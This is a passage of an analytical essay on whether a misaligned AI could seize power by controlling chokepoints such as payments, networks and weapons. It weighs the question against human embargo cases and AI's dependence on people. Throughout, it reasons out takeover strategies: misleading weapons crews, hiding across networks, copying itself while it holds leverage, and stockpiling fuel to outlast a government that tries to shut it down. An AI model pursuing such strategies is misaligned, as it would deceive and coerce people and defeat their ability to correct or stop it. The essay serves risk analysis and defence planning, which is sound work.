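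Regulators became more worried during 2026. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) discussed how AI agents are changing cyber risk, markets and payments. According to Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, she said existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that it was probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything they do. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

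Britain also has legal powers to supervise technology companies that many banks depend on, but had not used them by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister said then that the government expected to choose the first companies to supervise that year. The unused powers matter for the chokepoint view because several banks could hand decisions to AI agents from one supplier, and each would see only its own exposure.

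### Payments: manual overrides

People can still stop most of the financial system on purpose. For most of the trading day, US exchanges suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the main stock index falls 7%. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Such controls help only if people use them in time. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to find the problem.

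Banks can also make some payments by hand. In October 2014 the Bank of England's settlement system failed for about nine hours. Staff processed the most important payments manually and kept the system open into the evening to finish the rest. There were well over 100,000 payments that day, too many to process by hand.

Many settlement systems close every night, which gives staff some time to compare records before the next day. Two-thirds of the systems in Central Banking's *Payments 2026* survey (2026) still run for only 7 to 12 hours a day. Longer hours are convenient for customers but leave less time to catch a mistake or manipulation.

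The most encouraging example of a long breakdown in payments is Ireland in 1970, when a strike closed the main banks for about six months. People kept writing checks, although no bank could clear them. Shopkeepers and pub owners accepted the checks because they knew their customers and could judge who would be able to pay. The economy kept going. But Ireland was a small country where much business was local, and people expected the banks to reopen. A supermarket chain that orders food automatically from strangers would find it harder to trade this way today. Still, the Irish case makes it doubtful that control of payments alone could force a country to surrender.

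### Networks: the CrowdStrike outage

Of the four systems, computer networks show up least in economic statistics, partly because so much shared software is free. Millions of organizations run their own machines, but they use the same few operating systems, cloud companies and security products. A fault in one product can therefore stop machines in thousands of otherwise unconnected organizations.

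On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many of the computers could not start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% were working again. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover and canceled around 7,000 flights.

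CrowdStrike's yearly sales were about $3 billion at the time, or 0.003% of world output. Parametrix, which analyzes such failures for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. These direct US losses were larger than CrowdStrike's worldwide sales for a year, but they were only about 0.02% of yearly US output, because most computers were unaffected and the worst was over within days.

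The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so nobody tried to undo the repairs. A hostile AI could attack again while technicians worked, or damage the backups they needed. But the outage gave nobody control of anything, because neither CrowdStrike nor Delta could use the crashed computers.

### Networks: finding a flaw, getting in and staying in

To control a network, an attacker has to find a weakness, use it to get in, and keep that access while defenders look for intruders. AI has become very good at the first two steps, at least in tests, but there is much less evidence about the third.

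In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, including a few large technology companies, so that they could repair their software first. IAPS, a policy institute, called the trend a national security risk that needed urgent action in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic (2026) announced a public version whose safeguards send some requests to a weaker model.

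Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, so Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026). Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known security flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

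The evidence on finding new flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in this area may be that it wastes less of people's time, because it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws matter.

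Real break-ins usually involve many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a large improvement on simulated attacks with several stages. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed each time. But Quinn reports for the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not tell whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems. A simulation without a capable human defender gives little evidence about whether an AI could keep control of a power company for a week.

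Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, gave a rough test of what happens outside the laboratory. The PHP project released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, after researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to look for weaknesses (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites were repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open on purpose, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

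This is good evidence that a dangerous flaw in widely used software does not automatically give attackers control of the organizations that use it. Defenders learned of the flaws before most attackers could use them, and some were willing to close their own sites temporarily. Shared software also helped them, since one fix worked for everybody. But the case is weaker evidence about an AI that finds a flaw and tells no one, and a count of mass attacks would also miss quiet intruders.

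Defenders have most of their advantages once an AI has broken into a network and is trying to stay there. They can disconnect machines, restore old copies, replace equipment and, in the worst case, shut a site and send people in. An AI could respond by hiding in many places at once, so that nobody knew when the cleanup was complete. That would let it spy and steal for a long time, as human intruders have done. But to give orders to a whole network, it would have to act in ways that people notice, and it would then need a way to stop them from unplugging the machines.

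### Weapons: what AI may decide

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. That is 2.5% of world output, so even the most expensive of the four systems is a small part of the economy. Formal control is highly concentrated. The United States accounts for more than a third of the spending, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and within each country a handful of people can order an attack. In practice, power over weapons is spread among the soldiers who have to carry out the order, some of whom may refuse.

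AI now helps armies study images, suggest targets and steer drones. Some weapons choose and attack targets without further instructions once a person launches them. *New Russian Tech Aimed At Ukraine* describes the Zirka, an AI-guided drone that hunts other drones on its own after launch. Air defense systems have had automatic modes for decades, because an incoming missile may leave people no time to deliberate.

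The rules for weapons require human involvement, but they do not always require a person to approve each shot. A January 2023 US Defense Department directive says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement with no inspectors to check compliance.

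Human approval can also be a weak safeguard when people have to rely on a machine for their information. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraq-Kuwait border misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. A misaligned AI that controlled what officers saw on their screens could get them to fire weapons it had no permission to fire itself.

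This would probably not work for long. A false alarm might produce one attack, but a campaign takes weeks and involves thousands of people who talk to each other and see the results. Most military equipment today also needs human crews and has no internet connection. Steckler made this point about his company's helicopters and drones.

### Weapons: full automation

If machines replaced weapons crews, soldiers could no longer refuse orders. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, describes the extreme case on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She calls it "supremacy", the point at which an industry would produce more if all the people left it. Chess has already reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to the best programs.

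Cotra thinks that if AI reached supremacy in everything needed to produce AI, from mining and power plants to chip factories, it would have mastered so many physical skills that people would be worse than useless in war too. No country could then fight without its machines, so people would have no other army to use against them. Cotra considers a takeover at that stage "trivial" for AI systems that sought one.

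The conclusion is hard to dispute if the AI systems act together. If the American and Chinese militaries ran on systems with different goals, those systems might fight each other, though people might not benefit from that either. The order of events matters more to the dispute between the two views. In Cotra's account, AI has taken over mines, power plants and factories by the time armies are fully automated, so it would already produce a very large share of output. Control of weapons would make a takeover trivial, but at about the time the output-first view expects one anyway.

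The chokepoint view depends on armies automating much earlier than the rest of the economy, and they have reasons to. An army will pay far more than a factory for a machine that gives it an advantage, and it can't wait long if its enemy already has one. The Starlink cut-off adds another reason, because an autonomous drone can finish its mission even if its connection is cut or jammed. But generals do not want weapons that disobey, and a modern army uses a huge variety of equipment that would take years to replace.

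An AI might also need much less than full automation. The Turkish general staff counted about 8,600 soldiers in the 2016 coup attempt, or 1.5% of the armed forces. They lost, but they got far enough to bomb parliament, and in other countries forces of similar size have won because most of the army waited to see what would happen. A few thousand autonomous weapons around a capital might have the same effect. The outcome would depend on whether the forces still under human command were strong and quick enough to defeat the automated ones, not on what fraction of the army was automated.

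### Comparing the four systems

| System | Size | Who controls it | What control would give | Time to work around its loss | AI's role in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | About 1% of world output; Starlink under 0.01% | Several networks in most countries; one dominant satellite service | Denial, and a chance to mislead people who have weapons | Days for a poor substitute, years for an equal one | Selects and writes content; companies can turn it off |
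| Payments | Central settlement earns far less than 0.1% of world output | Central banks and a few private networks | Denial; command until officials cancel the transfers | Hours for urgent payments; months of improvising may be possible | Detects fraud and faults; made few core decisions in early 2026 |
| Computer networks | Hard to measure; CrowdStrike about 0.003% | A few suppliers of shared software, millions of operators | Widespread denial; command only while defenders can't remove the intruder | About a week after CrowdStrike; unknown against a determined attacker | Finds and exploits flaws, and helps repair them |
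| Weapons | 2.5% of world output | Governments, through soldiers who can refuse | Physical force, including against people who try to retake other systems | Perhaps never, if the weapons can defend themselves and get supplies | Guides some weapons after launch; people start most attacks |

Control of any one of these systems would probably not be decisive today. Communications, payments and computer networks all depend on machines that people can physically reach. An AI that took over a settlement system or a satellite network could cause enormous losses, but it would have no way of its own to keep engineers and police away from those machines.

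Unlike the other systems, weapons could be decisive alone, because whoever commands enough of them can protect everything else. This could happen if armies came to rely on automated weapons that people could not override or defeat. It would be possible with a system that accounts for only 2.5% of world output, so the chokepoint view is right that power does not require a large share of output. Whether it could happen while AI's share is still small depends on how soon generals automate their weapons, and nobody has good evidence on that.

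Until then, the other three systems matter most as ways to get armed people to help or stand aside. Stolen money could pay them, false messages could convince them that the other side had already won, and access to their networks could show who was wavering. Singh's officers changed sides for reasons like these. An AI that used several systems at once would not need to hold any of them for long.

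## How long chokepoint leverage has lasted in human conflicts

How long an AI would have to hold a system depends on how quickly people learn to manage without it. Human conflicts give some idea of the time scale. Since 2010, governments have cut their opponents off from oil, gas, rare metals and banking. Five facts matter in each case: what share of world output the side imposing the cut-off produced, what share of the input it controlled, how much harm it did at the worst point, how long its targets took to adapt, and what it got in return.

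### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Iran produces about 0.3% of world output at market exchange rates, but its coast runs along the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. Almost 21 million barrels of oil a day, about a fifth of the world's supply, passed through the strait in the first half of 2025, according to Ferragamo's *The Strait of Hormuz*. On February 28, 2026, a US and Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran began attacking ships in the strait, and vessel traffic fell by 70%. In the following months, Iran laid mines and repeatedly closed the strait to all traffic.

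The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialized countries, called the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market in the March issue of its *Oil Market Report* (2026). Gulf producers had few other ways to export their oil and soon ran short of places to store it, so they pumped less. In April their output was 14.4 million barrels a day below its pre-war level, according to the IEA. World supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, or about 12%.

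Iran had blocked a fifth of the world's oil, far less than the near-total control that Fishman requires of a chokepoint. Iran could still hurt almost everyone, because oil sells at a world price and users can't quickly replace it. More than 80% of the crude oil and liquefied gas that normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz goes to Asia, and only about 8% goes to the European Union and the United States (Soghom, 2026, *Iran’s attempt to weaponise the Strait of Hormuz has economically backfired*). But when Asian buyers lost their usual supply, they bid for other countries' oil, so Americans paid more too.

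The US Energy Information Administration expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. If the closure caused all of that slowdown, it reduced world output by about 0.4%, which is more than Iran produces in a year. This estimate is only a rough guide, since many other things affect growth, and it is close to Baqaee and Farhi's estimate for the oil shocks of the 1970s.

### The June deal and the second closure

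In April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. On June 18 the two countries signed an interim agreement under which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. The IEA reports that the United States also temporarily lifted restrictions on Iranian exports. By early July the price of North Sea crude had fallen to $68 a barrel, $2 below its pre-war level.

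The truce collapsed on July 8, less than three weeks after the agreement. Iran closed the strait again, and the United States resumed its blockade. Gulf exports, including oil that bypassed the strait, fell from 20 million barrels a day at the start of July to around 12 million later that month, according to the IEA.

Crude production losses were much smaller by the autumn than in the spring, but the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was higher. The monthly averages come from the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), including its July edition, and Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA sees Brent near $90/bbl in second-half 2026 amid Middle East disruptions* (2026).

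| Month in 2026 | Middle East crude production lost (million barrels a day) | Price of Brent crude (dollars a barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 10.9 | 107 |
| July | 5.0 | 84 |
| August | 6.7 | 91 |
| October | 2.5 | 124 |

Stockpiles explain much of the difference. In March, the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the Oil & Gas Journal reported, and China also used its own stocks. By the end of July, the world's known oil stocks had fallen by 410 million barrels. These reserves softened the effect of the first closure, but less oil was left in them by the autumn. Attacks on tankers, including some in the Black Sea as part of the war between Russia and Ukraine, also left fewer ships available. A country can seem to have adapted to a shortage when it is only using up its reserves.

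### How the oil got out, and what it cost

More lasting adjustments took longer. Saudi Arabia sent oil through a pipeline to the Red Sea, and crews transferred oil between ships off the coast of Oman. Some tankers crossed the strait with their tracking signals off ("dark crossings"), according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). People also used less oil. The EIA expects world consumption to fall by 2 million barrels a day in 2026, and Soghom reports an IEA estimate that China cut its crude imports by about 40%.

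By October, Gulf crude exports had recovered to 15 million barrels a day, about 82% of their pre-war level. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports that total oil exports were still 26% below normal because exports of refined fuels and liquefied petroleum gas were only about half their old volume. Diesel remained scarce, and in Europe it cost 77% more than before the war. Even so, the IEA expected world oil supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of the year, and Brent fell below $100 a barrel on November 4.

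The strait was still dangerous in December. Gulf exports averaged over 83% of their pre-war level in the first 25 days of November, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf oil exports edge down in November* (2026), despite attacks on at least 16 of the largest type of tanker that month. Since February, the International Maritime Organization has confirmed 26 deaths and 147 incidents that damaged ships. Ships without tracking signals used a narrow corridor off Oman that US forces patrolled, but Stephen N R (2026), in *Hormuz turns into war zone*, counts 69 lost American drones and 15 ships hit despite US protection.

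Iran could also decide, to some extent, who passed safely. In mid-November, most ships that broadcast their position used the route along Iran's coast, while most of the missile and drone strikes reported since July had been on the southern route. Iran threatened to charge for passage. This control was closer to command than a simple blockade would have been, though it applied to only part of the traffic.

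### Did the closure pay off for Iran?

One reading is that the closure forced the United States, the world's strongest military power, to make concessions. Ferragamo quotes the defense writer Max Boot, who noted that critics of the June deal saw it as appeasement after the United States had failed to reopen the strait by force. The deal left the dispute over Iran's nuclear program for later talks. McCoy (2026) goes further in *The Waters That End Empires*, treating the loss of control over Hormuz and the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, as a step in the decline of American power.

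Soghom argues instead that the closure hurt Iran most. No Iranian tanker got through the blockade between April 13 and June 18, food prices more than doubled in a year, and Iran's monthly non-oil trade with China fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The IEA puts Iran's crude output in June at 2.3 million barrels a day, although it could sustain 3.8 million. Iran's Arab neighbors recovered faster.

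Both readings fit the facts, but each leaves something out. The main US concession was to lift a blockade it had started in April, and it withdrew that concession within a month. Negotiators were still discussing the same exchange when they met in New York in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). As for Iran, much of its loss came from the war and the American blockade. Those losses resulted from closing the strait only if Iran would have avoided them by leaving it open.

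The two readings also differ in what counts as success. Iran's economy suffered far more than its opponents' did, but its government had just lost its leader to an airstrike and may have cared more about surviving. Nine months later it was still in power and still negotiating. Fishman's condition that the party using a chokepoint must suffer less than its target may therefore be too strict for a party that believes its survival is at stake. A misaligned AI that expected people to shut it down might be in that position.

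### Russia and the financial sanctions of 2022

After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, it prepared for sanctions by developing its own payment system and connecting to systems based in China. Clayton and colleagues think this greatly reduced the financial power that the United States and its allies had over Russia, since even a small alternative weakens a threat. These countries produced more than half of world output in 2022, so their sanctions on Russia were not a case of a small economy coercing a large one.

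From 2015, Russia required Visa and Mastercard to send domestic payments through a Russian processing center. So when both companies left in March 2022, the cards that Russian banks had issued kept working inside the country.

The allies also removed major Russian banks from SWIFT and froze roughly $300 billion of the central bank's reserves, about half the total. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's output would fall by 8.5% that year, and the World Bank forecast 11.2%. Output actually fell by between 1 and 2%, and Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine.

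Preparation was only part of the reason. The sanctions also exempted energy payments, and high oil and gas prices brought Russia a great deal of money in 2022. But Russia's alternative depended on banks that still wanted access to the dollar. After the United States threatened in December 2023 to sanction foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments.

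### Germany without Russian gas

Russia produced about 2% of world output in 2021 and supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports. In June 2022 the state company Gazprom cut deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% of capacity. It cut them to 20% in July and stopped them around the end of August. European gas had usually cost around €20 per megawatt-hour before 2021, but briefly cost more than €300 in August 2022.

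Germans had argued since March about how much a cut-off of Russian energy would hurt their economy. Nine economists, including David Baqaee, used his work with Farhi to estimate that an immediate end to imports would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed such calculations as irresponsible. The German central bank warned in April that output in 2022 could be up to 5% lower than otherwise, and some industry leaders predicted much worse.

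Germany's economy grew by just under 2% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Before the invasion, the government had expected 3.6% growth in 2022. The shortfall of about 2 percentage points includes the effects of the war and of energy prices that were already high, so the cut-off alone probably reduced growth by less. The nine economists' forecast was much closer than predictions of an industrial collapse.

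Households and companies used about a fifth less gas than usual over the following winter. Germany bought more gas from Norway and other suppliers and filled its storage. In December it opened its first terminal for liquefied gas, less than ten months after deciding to build one. By February 2023 the price was below €60.

The test was easier than the one in the forecasts, because Russian gas kept flowing through the spring and the winter was mild. Makers of chemicals and other energy-intensive products also suffered lasting losses. Russia got several European companies to pay for gas through accounts at a Russian bank, as it had demanded in the spring, but it did not get Germany to stop arming Ukraine, and Gazprom lost most of its best market.

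### China's rare earths in 2010 and 2025

In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months, though China denied that it had ordered an embargo. China then produced about 9% of world economic output but mined about 97% of the world's rare earths. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports that shipments had stopped. It had other reasons to end the dispute, so nobody can be sure how much the stoppage influenced its decision.

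China had also reduced its export quotas that summer, and the prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011. Manufacturers then learned to use less of them, smugglers moved them out of China, and Japan helped pay for an Australian mining company's expansion. By 2013, prices had fallen most of the way back. But low prices made new mines unprofitable, the main American producer went bankrupt in 2015, and the world still depended on China for rare earths.

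China used this dependence again in April 2025. In response to new American tariffs, it began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, some carmakers had to stop production lines. By then China produced about 17% of the world's economic output, and it still refined about 90% of the world's rare earths. Over the summer, the United States relaxed some of its own export restrictions, including those on chip-design software. China announced much broader controls in October. Under a deal reached three weeks later, China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year, and the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended a rule that would have restricted sales to thousands of Chinese-owned companies.

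China's 2025 export controls brought the clearest concessions of all these cases. China could threaten serious harm while giving up very little export income, and it asked for things the United States could grant without much danger to itself.

### The pattern and its exceptions

| Case | Share of world output | Share of the input | Worst harm | Time to adapt | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
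| Iran, 2026 | 0.3% | Route for a fifth of the world's oil | World oil supply down 12% | Eight months for about three-quarters of Gulf exports | A truce and an end to the blockade, both lost within a month |
| US and allies against Russia, 2022 | Over 50% | Most international finance | Russian output down 1–2% | Eight years of preparation | No withdrawal from Ukraine |
| Russia against Germany, 2022 | 2% | 55% of Germany's gas imports | Under about 2% of German output | Less than a year | A change in how companies paid |
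| China against Japan, 2010 | 9% | 97% of rare-earth mining | Prices up about tenfold | Two to three years, then dependence returned | Perhaps the captain's release |
| China against the US, 2025 | 17% | 90% of rare-earth refining | Some car production stopped | Years, and still incomplete | Lower tariffs and looser export rules |

A country can do more damage than the size of its economy suggests, as Iran and Russia both did. But its targets adapt, usually within months for energy and within years for specialized materials. The concessions it wins tend to be limited or easy to reverse, and none of these governments gained control over another country.

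Force can slow the decline. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, started attacking ships near the Bab al-Mandab in 2023. Two years of American and British airstrikes did not stop them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026). Shipping companies adapted quickly by sailing around Africa, but they had to keep paying for the longer voyage. Sharifi concluded in *Iran's Hormuz Leverage Is Fading, But It Isn't Gone* (October 2026) that Iran likewise kept some of its leverage because it could keep hitting ships.

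The rare-earth cases are another exception, because leverage returned after people thought they had dealt with the problem. Alternatives cost money every year, and companies stop paying for them once the original supplier is cheap and seems reliable.

The historical record is also biased. Clayton and colleagues point out that the strongest threats are never carried out, because the target gives in first. A list of actual cut-offs therefore contains too many threats that failed. Some governments may have made large concessions in private to avoid crises that never became public.

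### Speed and lasting gains

An AI could disable a system and make its demands within an hour, while people had only their reserves to rely on. But people would need time to give it anything valuable. The United States and Iran took more than three months to reach their first deal. Japan could release a fishing captain in days, but no government could hand over its army that quickly, even if it wanted to.

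An AI would gain the most from quick concessions that people can't take back. Iran lost its gains when American warships resumed the blockade. If an AI instead demanded access to many computers and copied itself onto others while it had that access, restoring the original system would not remove those copies. So a few days of leverage might be worth more to an AI than to a government, if the AI could get its copies somewhere safe.

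### Several chokepoints at once

People adapt to the loss of one system by relying on others. Germany, for example, needed foreign suppliers, ships, banks and working communications to replace Russian gas. If an attacker disabled several systems at once, many of the substitutes would fail too. In a power cut, phone masts often have only a few hours of battery, and engineers need communications to restart the grid.

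The war in the Gulf is a limited test of how long chokepoint leverage lasts. Saudi Arabia's main pipeline around Hormuz ends on the Red Sea, and tankers taking the short route from there to Asia must pass the Bab al-Mandab, where Iran's Houthi allies could attack them. In August the IEA listed both straits as obstacles to recovery, but exports had risen a great deal by October. The two linked chokepoints delayed the adjustment but did not prevent it, perhaps because ships could still get through both at some risk.

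### Concealment before use

Iran had threatened to close the strait before, in 2019, and American warships had escorted tankers there in 1987. Saudi Arabia built its pipeline to the Red Sea in the early 1980s, during the war between Iran and Iraq. Much of the adaptation in 2026 looked quick because countries had prepared for it decades earlier, just as Russia had prepared in the years after 2014. People would have no such warning if an AI secretly gained access to a system.

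General precautions, such as backup copies, spare equipment and staff who can work by hand, still help against an unknown threat. Germany is also an encouraging case, since it had made few preparations for losing Russian gas, although it got some warning because deliveries fell in stages over the summer.

Staying hidden also gets harder as an AI takes over more systems. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each month of discovering an intruder in any one system. If the discoveries are independent, an AI has a 53% chance of staying hidden for six months in one system, but only a 4% chance of staying hidden that long in all of five systems. Finding it in one system would prompt people to search the others. An AI that wanted to control several chokepoints at once might therefore have to take them quickly, before it had learned how to keep them.

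### Defenders with AI

People would have their own AI systems to find the intruder, repair software and plan around the loss. These could cut software recovery from weeks to hours if the defenders could trust them. If the attacker and the defenders' AI came from the same company, they might fail together or even cooperate, as Christiano fears. Organizations could reduce that risk by keeping older or independently trained systems for emergencies, though these might be less capable than the attacker.

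AI would help less where recovery depends on physical work. It could have found better routes for tankers in March 2026, but the tankers would still have needed safe passage. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States tried every economic tool it had within weeks of the closure, and none made up for the lack of a usable export route. An AI that only locked people out of computers would be in a weaker position than Iran was, unless it also had weapons to keep engineers away.

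## Whether leverage survives AI's dependence on people

Weapons that kept engineers away would create a new problem for the AI, because it needs engineers. People make its chips, repair its data centers and run the power plants that supply its electricity. So people hold chokepoints over AI too, which is probably the best objection to the chokepoint view. An AI that stopped payments or fuel deliveries for long would also stop the power plants and chip factories it depends on. Payments and fuel deliveries would then fail Fishman's test for a usable chokepoint, because cutting them off would hurt the AI too.

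### What people can cut off

Electricity gives people the fastest leverage. A data center that loses grid power has to rely on batteries and generators, often with fuel for only a day or two. Large data centers usually have their own connections to the grid, so a utility can disconnect one without cutting power to the nearest town. An AI that blacked out a whole region would have more trouble keeping power on at the data centers it runs on.

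Refusing to do repairs would take longer to work. When Meta trained a language model on about 16,000 chips, as it reported in 2024, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required substantial work by staff. But software can't replace a burnt-out chip or a leaking pipe, so an abandoned data center would lose capacity month by month.

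A halt in chip production would take longest to matter, since AI chips last for several years. An AI that already had plenty could wait a long time for new ones.

All these measures work best against an AI that runs in a few known buildings. If copies are running on rented computers in several countries, someone has to find them and then persuade each government to act. In the scenario AI 2027, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, in which case it would need only that one country to keep supplying it.

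### A standoff with invented numbers

Suppose an AI takes over the software that schedules a country's freight, stops all deliveries and demands money. The government refuses and disconnects the AI's data centers from the grid. In this example:

- Each day without deliveries costs the country $10 billion.
- After 30 days, shortages of food and medicine force the government to give in.
- The AI can run on stored fuel for a limited number of days.
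- Deliveries resume as soon as the AI stops running.

| Days the AI can run on stored fuel | Who has to stop first | What refusing costs the country |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The AI | $20 billion |
| 20 | The AI | $200 billion |
| 29 | The AI | $290 billion |
| 31 | The country | $300 billion, and it still has to give in |

If both sides know these numbers, an AI with two days of fuel can't get more than $20 billion. It may get nothing, because the government might not believe the AI would carry out a threat that ends with it being switched off. An AI with 20 days of fuel would also lose in the end, but the government might pay a lot to avoid the wait.

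With 31 days of fuel, the AI outlasts the country, which can last 30. The cost of waiting for the AI to stop no longer limits its demands, so it can ask for whatever the government would give up to avoid mass hunger. Going from 29 to 31 days of fuel changes the outcome far more than going from 2 to 29. Greater damage would not have the same effect, because a country that lost $20 billion a day but could still last 30 days would outlast an AI with two days of fuel.

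Both sides can prepare. The country can store medicine and train dispatchers to send out trucks by phone, while the AI can stockpile fuel or secretly copy itself to other data centers. They can also misjudge each other. A government that expected the AI to last two days may find it still running after two weeks and not know whether it will stop tomorrow or next year.

The assumption that deliveries resume immediately favors the country, because the damage can last after the attacker is stopped. When criminals encrypt a hospital's records, the records stay locked even if the police seize the criminals' computers. If the AI's sabotage took 40 days to repair, the country would run out of supplies on day 30 even if the AI had stopped on day 2. Both sides would lose, so an AI would have little reason to start such a fight unless it expected people to shut it down anyway.

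### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that did not need people could hold out indefinitely. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Without people, AI systems would need robots to maintain their power supply and buildings just to keep running. To grow, they could at first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. They would also need substitutes for materials that ran out and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

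Cotra's milestone requires more than ability. An AI might be able to do all of these jobs while people still ran the power plants. If everyone died at that point, it might not be able to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. The milestone therefore depends on how widely people have put AI and robots to work, much as the output-first view does. Cotra expects the AI industry, which has few regulations and is eager to automate, to do this quickly. Once AI has the necessary skills, she doubts that practical obstacles would delay its use there by more than a couple of years.

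In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In his exchange with her, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never exist.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had written about sidewalk robots that delivered lunches at a university and seemed about to appear everywhere. Their company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still haven't spread that widely. Human hands are also hard to copy, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is no use to a factory. Even after someone builds a robot that can do what a person can, Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more that are cheap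 and easy to repair.

He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra thinks that today's robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. She notes that chip production is already holding back AI companies, which gives them a strong reason to train AI to do chip workers' jobs. A sufficiently general AI could also learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error. She also allows that very intelligent systems might design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology and never need large numbers of robots.

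Lee has the better evidence about how fast robots have spread so far. But human engineers designed those robots and companies with thin profits sold them, so that record may be a poor guide to how fast robots would spread if AI did the engineering. There is no comparable evidence for self-replicating machines, and anyone who thinks there is a substantial chance of such machines will expect AI to become self-sufficient much sooner than Lee does.

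### Measuring dependence by removing people or AI

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left it, or if all the AI systems did. She names three milestones:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines could produce something without people, however little.
- **Parity** is the point at which losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
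- **Supremacy** is the point at which output would rise if the people left, as in chess.

Farming has not even reached adequacy. If nobody could work on a farm, every tractor would stand still and output would fall by 100%. Cotra thinks output would probably also fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. The two losses would add up to more than 190% because people and machines need each other. Neither loss is a share of output, since shares can't add up to more than 100%.

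Here is how an imaginary industry might pass the milestones if its normal output is always 100:

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 |

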